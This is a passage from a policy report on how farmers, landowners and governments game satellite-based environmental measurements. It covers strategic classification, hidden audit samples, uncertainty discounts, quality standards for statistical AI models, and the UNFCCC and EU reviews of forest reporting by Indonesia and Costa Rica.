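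### Rules that anticipate manipulation

Computer scientists study the first kind of gaming under the name "strategic classification". In a 2016 paper of that title, Hardt and colleagues describe it as a game with two moves. An institution publishes a rule for sorting people, and each person then decides whether a better result is worth the effort or expense of changing their data. The institution should therefore choose the rule that will work best after people have responded to it, which may not be the rule that best fits past data.

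Suppose a lender wants to approve farms that score at least 60 on an environmental index, and any farm can raise its score by up to 10 points through cosmetic changes that cost less than the loan is worth. If the lender sets the threshold at 60, farms with a true score of 50 can pass. If it sets the threshold at 70, only farms with a true score of at least 60 can pass, but a farm with a true score of 65 has to pay for cosmetic changes to get a loan it deserves. Milli and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, find that this burden can fall hardest on groups that already have lower scores.

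Another approach gives less weight to data that people can easily change. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) tested this approach in Kenya with a smartphone app that paid people according to how they used their phones. Once people knew how the rules worked, rules that accounted for how hard the data were to manipulate performed better than standard ones.

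Brazil's credit check has a rule of this kind, whether or not anyone designed it for that purpose. It adds up all the clearing on a property, so an owner gains nothing by splitting one clearing into several, provided that the ministry's data include the smaller outlines. Lowering the size limit alone would help less, because owners could split their clearings further. Splitting would become expensive at some point, because tiny scattered fields are hard to farm.

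The theory is less helpful for India's fires. Farmers lose almost nothing by waiting until 5 pm to light them. No threshold applied to a 1:30 pm image can detect a fire that has not started, so the authorities have to observe something else.

### Fixed methods, hidden samples and random checks

The simplest protection against the five-map problem is to fix the method before anyone knows the results. A country would record its map, threshold, growth rates and error calculation with an outside body at the start of the period. If it later found a better method, it would recalculate the earlier years and publish both versions. With one map chosen in advance, the average overstatement falls from 11.6% to zero, although any single report still has an error of 10%.

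People can still game a fixed method by reading it before they choose what to do. California's benchmarks were public and fixed, so owners could work out what they would earn before deciding whether to join. The times when the fire satellites pass overhead are also public.

A government can publish its method and still hide the locations of its checks. In a hidden audit sample, an outside body draws random locations, keeps them secret until the reporting period ends, and draws new ones for the next period. Farmers and mapmakers cannot prepare for a check if they do not know where it will be.

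Such a sample could largely settle the dispute in Punjab. Suppose farmers burned 60% of rice fields in 2022 and 38% in 2025, a fall of 37%. With 1,000 random fields in each year, the confidence intervals would be about ±3 percentage points. If burning had fallen by 90%, the 2025 sample would have found about 6%. Because ploughing hides the burn scar, inspectors would have to examine each field several times between harvest and sowing, or use frequent detailed images. Shaastra's *No smoke without fire* reports that CEEW bought very detailed images of 74 square kilometres of Punjab for two consecutive days in November 2020. An audit that used images would need similar ones for random places throughout the season.

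India already makes field checks, but they cannot reveal fires that satellites miss. Hindustan Times' *With 500 cases in 72 hours, Punjab stubble burning count rises* (2026) reports that by early November inspectors had confirmed burning at 663 of 1,380 fields, or 48%. If inspectors visited these fields because a satellite had flagged them, the 48% estimates the share of flags that are correct. It may be too low, since farmers may have ploughed some burned fields before inspectors arrived. To estimate how many fires the satellites miss, inspectors would also need to visit randomly chosen fields without a flag.

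Measuring burning takes far fewer visits than deterring it. If burning saves a farmer 10,000 rupees and the fine is 30,000, a farmer who thinks only of money will stop when the chance of inspection exceeds one in three. Inspecting that share of Punjab's farms would take hundreds of thousands of visits, whereas visiting 1,000 fields is enough to estimate the burnt share. Measurement also works best when it leads to no fines, because then nobody has a reason to hide a burnt field from the auditor or bribe an inspector. Richards and colleagues also recommend separating monitoring systems from enforcement.

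In Australia, field crews could measure tree growth at random points in the credited areas and on similar land outside them. That would test both the model and the claim that the projects caused the growth. In California, the problem was the benchmark, so measuring a sample of trees would not have revealed it. An audit there would have to recalculate the benchmark from plots in comparable forest, as Badgley and colleagues did.

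Independent sensors are most useful when they fail in different circumstances from the official sensor. A satellite that observes all day detects evening fires, and a map of burn scars shows fires that no satellite recorded while they burned. But farmers can respond to these too, by lighting smaller fires or ploughing sooner. Adding a sensor also makes new figures hard to compare with earlier ones. Mongabay's *New satellite data reveals forest loss far greater than expected* (2018) reports that one monitoring system recorded 184 square kilometres of forest loss in the Brazilian Amazon in December 2017, 20 times the figure for December 2016. The system had added radar, so without a period when the old and new methods both ran, analysts cannot tell how much of the increase came from better detection and how much from more clearing.

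### Discounts for uncertainty

A payer can also pay less when the estimate is more uncertain. The Architecture for REDD+ Transactions, which issues credits to countries and large regions, deducts 0.524 standard errors from the estimate. If the estimate is unbiased, the payer still has a 30% chance of paying for more than the country achieved. The next table applies this rule to the REDD+ example, where the true reduction is 0.66 Mt and the price is $5 a tonne. The results are averages and assume the benchmark is known.

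| How the country estimates its emissions | Standard error (Mt) | Deduction (Mt) | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One map fixed in advance, 10% error | 0.48 | 0.25 | $2.0 million |
| Better measurement, 5% error | 0.24 | 0.13 | $2.7 million |
| Lowest of five maps, each with 10% error | 0.48 | 0.25 | $4.8 million |

Halving the error earns the country about $0.6 million more a year. If it relied on a random sample, this would take four times as many points. Going from 500 points to 2,000 would cost $75,000 at $50 per added point, so the discount gives the country a good reason to measure better.

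The last row shows that a discount does not catch a country that picks the lowest of five maps. Its standard error and deduction are the same as an honest country's, so it still receives well over the $3.3 million that its true reduction is worth. A discount can even reward careless statistics, because the deduction depends on the uncertainty the country reports. A country that treated the errors of neighbouring pixels as independent would report almost no uncertainty and have almost nothing deducted. The payer therefore has to prescribe how to calculate the standard error, or have someone other than the country calculate it.

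Some discounts also try to cover bias. *Quantifying and mitigating bias and increased variability* (Golinkoff, Zapata-Cuartas and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem behind the California case, where an estimate for a large region was applied to one property. It compares large-scale estimates with direct measurements in many smaller areas, and uses the spread of the differences to set a deduction for properties without plots. The American Carbon Registry, which issues offset credits, has adopted the method for small private forests. All of the paper's authors work for Finite Carbon, which develops such projects and would save money on fieldwork, but the method does deduct for errors that many other rules ignore.

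How well the deduction prevents excess credit depends on which owners join. As a simplified example, suppose the map's regional estimate differs from the true biomass of individual properties with a standard deviation of 40 t/ha, and the registry deducts 51 t/ha, so that only one property in ten would receive too much credit. If owners joined without knowing their own stocks, the registry would on average credit much less biomass than the forests held. But owners can measure their own trees. If only those whose forests the map overstates by more than 51 t/ha joined, the average overstatement would be 70 t/ha, and every one of them would receive too much credit, by 19 t/ha on average.

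A larger deduction would discourage owners who enrol because the map errs in their favour, but it would also drive away more owners whose forests the map describes correctly. Measuring a random sample of the enrolled properties would reveal the excess credit, because the map's average error on those properties would be far from its average error across the region. Crediting a whole state or country removes the choice of which properties to enrol, although its government still chooses the method and helps to set the reference level.

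## Review by statistical offices and treaty bodies

A government that chooses its own method and helps set its own reference level needs someone else to check both. How much checking a figure gets depends on where it is reported. Statistical offices mostly apply written quality standards to their own work, while foreign experts examine the reports that countries submit under the Paris Agreement. Those experts can ask for a lot of material, but their published reports give little sign that they re-examine the reference labels used to judge a map's accuracy.

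### Quality standards for algorithms

Statistical offices had quality frameworks long before they used machine learning, but those frameworks were designed for traditional methods and finished statistics. Yung, Tam and colleagues (2022) added the Quality Framework for Statistical Algorithms, which came out of an international project on modernising official statistics. It covers intermediate outputs, such as the occupation code on a survey record or the crop type of a pixel. Offices still need the older frameworks alongside it, because a crop map can meet a standard for classification and still give a biased total.

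Dumpert (2025), in *On the Interplay of Legal Requirements, Quality Aspects and Ethical Risks*, reports that six quality dimensions derived from the framework are now binding for Germany's official statistics: accuracy, robustness, explainability, reproducibility, timeliness and cost-effectiveness. For robustness, an office has to define which results it tests for stability, such as individual predictions or a published total. This matters because retraining a model can change its predictions for thousands of pixels while the total barely changes.

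Dumpert, of Germany's Federal Statistical Office, argues that a wrong code for one person is not critical as long as the statistic is accurate enough. That is reasonable for a national total, but not for a map that other bodies reuse to make decisions about individual farms. Dumpert also describes the quality frameworks as commitments that statistical authorities make to themselves, so they do not guarantee that an outsider will check the work.

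European offices are still writing their shared rules. AIML4OS, a four-year project on AI in official statistics, began in April 2024 and has 16 participating countries. According to its *Newsletter #6*, the project's standards team met in the Netherlands in March 2026 to work on a single framework for statistical models, machine learning and generative AI. The team expects most of the framework to be in place by the end of 2026 and plans to add examples in the first half of 2027. The project's land cover and crop-mapping teams have been preparing to run their models on whole countries, so the models may be ready before the standards.

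### What a quality report leaves out

An ordinary quality report describes the survey, the response rate and the sampling error. If a model helped produce the figure, the report needs more detail in five areas.

| Area | What the office should record | Example for a crop map |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Where the labels came from, what they leave out, and what nobody knows about a bought-in model | The districts where people labelled fields |
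| Transparency | Which steps the model performs, and when a person takes over | The probability below which an interpreter checks a field |
| Validation | Accuracy against a trusted source, by region and over time | Separate error rates for Java and Papua |
| Uncertainty | The error from sampling and the error from the model, or a statement that the office cannot separate them | How far the total moves when the office retrains the model on different fields |
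| Reproducibility | The model version, its settings and the exact data | A stored copy of the model behind each year's total |

The training data and the validation record belong together, as a case from the US Census Bureau shows. A language model there agreed with expert coders on 81% of occupations when it coded people's answers to a census survey, but on only 42% when it coded the job descriptions on their tax returns, which are shorter and vaguer. Reporting only the 81% would mislead anyone who wanted to use the model on tax data.

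To estimate the error from the model, an office can retrain it on many random resamples of the training data and see how much the total varies. If the total varies by 3% and the sampling error is 4%, the combined error is 5%, provided the two are independent. This method does not detect bias that all the retrained versions share. An office that buys a large model cannot retrain it, so it can only vary the settings and inputs and report how much the total changes. An office that corrects its total with a probability sample has less need for an estimate of model error.

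Small offices often have too few field plots to keep some out of training. They can instead use cross-fitting, which rotates the plots through training and testing, as cross-validation does, and uses the errors on the held-out plots to correct the total.

### Scoring a model over successive rounds

Most accuracy scores describe a model at the time its makers tested it. An office that publishes every month or year can test the model again each round by recording its estimate and interval before the reference data arrive and scoring them afterwards. The statistician Philip Dawid set out this approach in 1984 and called it "prequential", from "predictive" and "sequential".

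The scores become more informative as they accumulate. If a model's 95% intervals are well calibrated, about one in twenty will miss. Three misses in ten independent rounds would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so the office should suspect that the intervals are too narrow or that the model has drifted. Six errors in a row in the same direction would happen by chance about 3% of the time. The intervals must also allow for error in the reference figure, or an accurate model will seem to fail.

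Testing a model against ten rounds of a yearly statistic takes ten years, while Indonesia's monthly rice survey could supply ten rounds in less than a year. However, neighbouring months share the same weather and often the same crop, so these rounds would provide less information than ten independent tests. The survey also supplies the model's labels, so the statistics agency could get a cleaner test by withholding a random tenth of its survey squares from the model. Offices will always be tempted to train on such data instead, because any data good enough to test a model could also improve it.

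### Private suppliers

The main methods of twentieth-century official statistics came from universities and statistical offices, which published them for anyone to test. Private companies now build the most capable AI models. An office that uses one may be unable to describe its training data, because the company keeps the data secret. The company may also update the model without telling the office, and the contract may stop the office from publishing its own tests or defending its method in public. This could become a legal problem in Germany. Dumpert notes that if an office cannot document the essential steps of its work, courts may be unable to review what it did.

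Offices can use a probability sample to correct a national total even if the model is secret, which removes part of the danger of secrecy. But they can't use the sample to learn why a prediction changed, and it helps little with small areas, where they most need a model.

Many statistical offices have escaped this kind of dependence before, by gradually moving their production systems from expensive proprietary software to R and Python, which are free. Foundation models will be harder to replace because training one takes more computing power than any statistical office has. In the meantime, an office that buys a model can protect itself by requiring the vendor to describe the training data, let the office publish its tests of the model, and give the notice of changes discussed earlier.

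### Five days in San José

Under the Paris Agreement, experts from other countries review a country's climate reporting. UNFCCC, the secretariat of the UN climate convention, organises the reviews and draws the experts from a roster. PATPA's *The Technical Expert Review (TER)* (2026), a presentation from a partnership that helps countries with climate reporting, lists what the experts examine: the greenhouse gas inventory, progress towards the country's target, and support provided to other countries. UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report* (2026) describes Costa Rica's review.

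| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | Costa Rica submits its report on the day of the deadline |
| 19 March 2025 | It submits the document explaining its inventory, 11 weeks late |
| 29 September 2025 | It submits the inventory's data tables, nine months late |
| 20–24 October 2025 | Seven experts review the report in San José |
| 28 May 2026 | UNFCCC publishes their findings |
| 31 December 2026 | Costa Rica's second report is due |

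The seven experts came from Algeria, Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Colombia and Georgia. They had a combined 35 working days in San José for the whole report, which covers energy, industry, farming, land, waste and progress towards a 2030 target. Land matters a great deal to that target because, by Costa Rica's figures, it absorbed 3.5 million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent in 2021, offsetting more than a fifth of the country's other emissions.

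The experts questioned officials and received the country's calculation sheets, where they found values that differed from the published ones. UNFCCC's addendum to the same report lists nine findings on land, none of which concerns the accuracy of the maps. Most concern documentation, such as missing references for equations or categories with different names in different tables. The finding most closely related to the maps is that Costa Rica had compared land cover over periods of several years, such as 1992–1997, and had not explained how it turned the changes into yearly figures.

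Reviewers sometimes test a number against outside evidence. In UNFCCC's published findings on Indonesia's inventory, reviewers noticed that reported fuel use in iron and steel had risen by 240% in a year, while an independent research centre's report showed growth of under 3%. Indonesia replied that the national data combined steel with other metals, whose smelters were expanding. The reviewers asked Indonesia to explain this in its next report. A similar test for forests would compare the national map with an independent map or a sample.

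### What a finding can compel

A finding cannot force a country to change the figure under review. The experts issue a "recommendation" when the country has not met a mandatory reporting rule and an "encouragement" when it has not met an optional one. In Costa Rica's case, both apply to its next report unless the experts specify otherwise. After the review, other governments can question the country in a multilateral session. Indonesia has already presented its first report in such a session.

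A compliance committee can also take up "significant and persistent inconsistencies" between a country's reports and the rules, but only with the country's consent. UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026) shows that in May 2026 the committee was still working out criteria for that phrase.

Countries also have little time to act on the findings before their next report. Second reports are due by 31 December 2026 (PATPA, *Lessons Learned from First Biennial Transparency Reports*). Costa Rica had seven months between the published review and that deadline. Experts reviewed Ghana's report in December 2025, but the UNFCCC published the result only on 4 September 2026, which left Ghana less than four months (UNFCCC, 2026). Countries see drafts earlier and can fix missing references quickly, but few could design and label a new national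 sample in that time.

The reviews also need many experts. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Technical reviews advance climate transparency, reporting capacity* reports that 225 took part in 29 reviews in the first half of 2025, or about eight per review. The lead reviewers note financial constraints and ask governments to release their experts from other duties. They have also asked the UNFCCC to explore ways of assessing how countries represent land and, if funding allows, to test a few AI tools for this.

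Developed countries' inventories get a shorter review in some years. The lead reviewers want these reviews to check consistency over time for only the latest five years. The check would then miss a change of mapping method made ten years ago, although that change could still distort the long-term trend. Governments are due to review the reporting rules by 2028.

### Indonesia's 950 plots

Countries that want payment for reducing forest emissions can attach a REDD+ annex to their transparency report. Two land specialists then analyse only the annex, in much more detail than the general review allows. UNFCCC's *Technical report on the technical analysis of the technical annex* (2026) covers Indonesia, and an equivalent UNFCCC report (2026) covers Costa Rica.

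| | Indonesia, March 2026 | Costa Rica, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed result | 123.9 Mt of CO₂ equivalent a year, 2021–2023 | 10.3 Mt of CO₂ in total, 2020–2023 |
| How the country measured area | People classified the maps by hand, then interpreted 950 sample plots | Pixel counts for deforestation and regrowth, a sample for changes inside old forest |
| Reported uncertainty | ±32.5% (95% confidence) | 62% (90% confidence) |
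| Reviewers' view of accuracy | Mostly accurate | Accurate, as far as they could judge |
| Left for later, among other things | A larger sample, a corrected formula, public calculation files | Uncertainty of changes inside old forest, better emission factors, soil carbon |

The summary of the Indonesian report gives the result as 69.0 Mt a year, but that figure is the country's emissions. The body of the report correctly gives the claimed reduction as 123.9 Mt, which is the reference level of 192.9 Mt minus those emissions.

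The reviewers examined Indonesia's sample closely. The reference level rests on 2,167 sample points and the new result on only 950, and Indonesia's explanations did not account for the drop. The uncertainty for deforestation rose from 25.3% to 38.5%, which the smaller sample alone could explain, since 25.3% × √(2,167 ÷ 950) is 38.2%. The same calculation gives 52% for forest degradation, but Indonesia reported 41.9%, so the way it divided the points between strata probably mattered too.

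Only 249 of the 950 points fell on land mapped as stable forest, which covers 91.3 million hectares, so each point represents about 367,000 hectares. The interpreters found no missed deforestation there, and the reviewers suspected that the sample was too small to detect it. If people had cleared 1% of that land, more than 900,000 hectares, there would still be about an 8% chance that none of 249 random points fell on a cleared area.

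A single missed clearing would have added 367,000 hectares to the estimate. At the 440 tonnes of CO₂ per hectare used in earlier examples, that is about 54 Mt a year over three years, or more than two fifths of the claimed reduction. The reported uncertainty probably omits this risk, as the usual formula does whenever a stratum's sample shows no loss.

The reviewers also found a mistake in a formula. Indonesia had correctly spread the carbon gained by new forest over 14 years, but then wrongly divided the yearly figure by three, the number of years in the period. If a hectare gains 140 tonnes in 14 years, the formula gives 3.3 tonnes a year instead of 10. The mistake worked against Indonesia by making its result too small. The reviewers listed the correction as a future improvement, and the claimed reduction stayed the same.

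The reviewers could find the mistake because they had the calculations. Indonesia had left its sampling method out of the annex, but when the reviewers asked, it supplied the sampling design, the instructions for interpreters and the spreadsheet behind its uncertainty estimate. The reviewers recommended that Indonesia publish this material.

### Costa Rica's rerun map

Costa Rica calculated its deforestation and regrowth by counting pixels. The reviewers asked why it did not use areas corrected with its reference sample. Costa Rica answered that it tracks many kinds of land-use change, and that a trial of denser sampling had greatly increased the cost and time. The reviewers commended the effort and asked for nothing more on this point.

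The original annex used preliminary areas. After finishing its accuracy assessment, Costa Rica updated the latest map, reran the classification and recalculated its areas. The revised areas showed less deforestation and more regrowth, which raised the four-year result by 21%, from 8.50 to 10.28 Mt. At the illustrative price of five dollars a tonne, the increase would be worth $8.9 million.

The reviewers were reassured because the new pixel counts fell within the sample's 90% confidence intervals, but a biased count can easily pass this test if the intervals are wide. The accuracy assessment also guided the map update, so if the same sample was used to test the new version, the test was not independent. Replacing preliminary data is normal, and none of this shows that the revision was wrong, but a fresh sample would have settled whether the new counts were accurate.

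The reviewers noted a flaw in Costa Rica's uncertainty calculation but did not ask for a correction. The calculation used the difference between the pixel count and the sample-based area as the uncertainty of the pixel count. In the earlier forest-loss example, where the map showed 20,000 hectares and the sample gave 25,800 ± 9,700, this method would give 20,000 ± 5,800, which keeps the biased estimate and makes the interval too narrow. If the two areas were equal, the calculated uncertainty would be zero, however few points the sample had.

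Two other problems affect the carbon figures. The emission factors for changes inside old forest come from weak or non-significant correlations between canopy cover and carbon. Costa Rica also assumes that people caused every canopy change within 500 metres of a road, outside protected areas, although storms and natural growth change the canopy too. The reviewers listed both for improvement. They also could not fully assess the areas of change inside old forest because uncertainty figures were missing, but their conclusion omits this reservation and describes the results as accurate to the extent possible.

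### The European Union's land-sector review

The European Union runs its own review of land-sector inventories, and the 2025 round covered the 27 member states, Iceland and Norway. *LULUCF NID Transparency Guidance* (Butlers, Rincón Cristóbal and colleagues, 2026) reports that 446 of the reviewers' 702 observations (64%) involved a lack of transparency, as did 171 of their 281 final recommendations (61%). Often the reviewers could not tell how a country had arrived at its figure.

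Many of these observations concerned land maps. Countries often combine old maps with newer satellite products without showing that the definitions match, and a mismatch can produce records of land-use changes that never happened. The reviewers found no widespread evidence of such errors. EU law requires countries to record where each change of land use takes place, but some inventory documents did not make clear whether the country did so for every year.

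Reviewers had similar questions about complex models. They asked how countries had calibrated the models, whether countries had checked the results against independent data, and whether the models were more accurate than simpler methods. Reviewers also noted that countries had submitted revised figures without an explanation, although countries are expected to justify recalculations under the inventory rules.

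Some figures that looked like errors turned out to be sound. For example, a country may report that clearing a hectare of forest releases more carbon than planting a hectare absorbs. This looks inconsistent, but both figures can be right if people mostly clear dense plantations and plant slow-growing native trees. Reviewers had to ask to find out, and Butlers and colleagues point out that such questions leave less time for checking accuracy.

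In one proposed check, someone who did not compile the inventory tries to answer 30 questions from the document alone, such as what resolution the land maps have or how uncertain the forest area estimate is. This takes about three hours. The compilers can then add any answers the reader could not find, though a complete document can still describe a biased map.

### A full audit file

An outsider would need six things to verify a forest figure from image to total. The table compares them with what reviewers received, according to the two REDD+ reports.

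| Item | What it would allow | What the two REDD+ reviews show |
|---|---|---|
| Code and model version | Repeating the classification, and detecting a change of method | Descriptions of the method, with no mention of code |
| Training data | Checking whether training and test points overlap | No mention |
| Sampling design | Checking that every location had a known chance of selection | Indonesia supplied it on request |
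| Raw reference labels | Checking the interpreters' decisions | No sign that reviewers examined individual points |
| Uncertainty calculation | Finding errors in the reported interval | Indonesia supplied its spreadsheet on request, and Costa Rica's was incomplete |
| Rerun by an outsider | Finding out whether someone else gets the same total | Reviewers checked the arithmetic but did not repeat the mapping |

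Reviewers can ask for any of these today, but they received most of what they needed to follow the calculation from hectares to tonnes and little that would let them check the hectare figures. Some items also depend on a country's methods. Indonesia's maps involve no trained model, so the equivalent of code is the manual its interpreters follow.

The labels are the most valuable missing item, and checking them need not take long. A spreadsheet with one row for each of Indonesia's 950 points, giving the stratum, the map's class and the interpreter's label, would let anyone recalculate the areas and their intervals. With the images as well, a reviewer could relabel the points. At ten minutes each, the 249 points in the stable-forest stratum would take one expert about 42 hours. This would test the labels in the stratum where a single error changes the result most, although it would not make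 the sample larger.

Rerunning the code can reveal an undocumented threshold or a missing file, but it won't expose a biased model, which gives the same biased map every time. If reviewers have time for only one check, they should check the labels. Venter and colleagues set a similar priority in the uncertainty audit they propose for ecosystem accounts, which starts from a probability sample.

### Sovereignty, cost and confidential plots

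Governments have reasons to resist such an audit. Article 13 of the Paris Agreement requires its transparency system to be non-intrusive, non-punitive and respectful of national sovereignty. Countries agreed to report on those terms, and some might report less if reviewers could demand their files. REDD+ annexes are voluntary, so a country that found the review too intrusive could stop submitting them. This objection is weaker when a country is paid under a contract, because the payer can require the audit file as a condition, and a country that objects can turn down the contract without breaking any treaty duty.

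Cost is a stronger objection to new fieldwork than to sharing existing files. Costa Rica's trial shows that denser sampling can be too expensive even for a country with a national network of plots, and countries with less capacity would need outside money for it. But a country that has already drawn a sample has to keep the labels anyway to calculate its own result.

Some plot locations should stay secret. Forest inventories return to the same plots for decades, and an owner who knew where a plot was might spare its trees or cut them early, and the plot would no longer represent the surrounding forest. Landowners may also have a right to privacy. Similar problems arise outside forestry. Costa Rica had only two cement plants until 2023, so figures for each plant would have exposed the companies' production, and the reviewers suggested publishing combined figures or an index instead.

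A country can publish its forest plot measurements without the coordinates, which is enough to check the arithmetic. To check the measurements themselves, reviewers need the locations, but they do not have to keep a copy. AIML4OS had the same problem with confidential data on Portuguese companies, so its Polish statisticians travelled to Portugal to train their models. A review team that visits a country for a week, as Costa Rica's did, could inspect the data for a random selection of plots on the forest agency's computers. Points that interpreters read from satellite images are easier to share. An outside body that uses a hidden audit sample of these points can release them after the reporting period ends.
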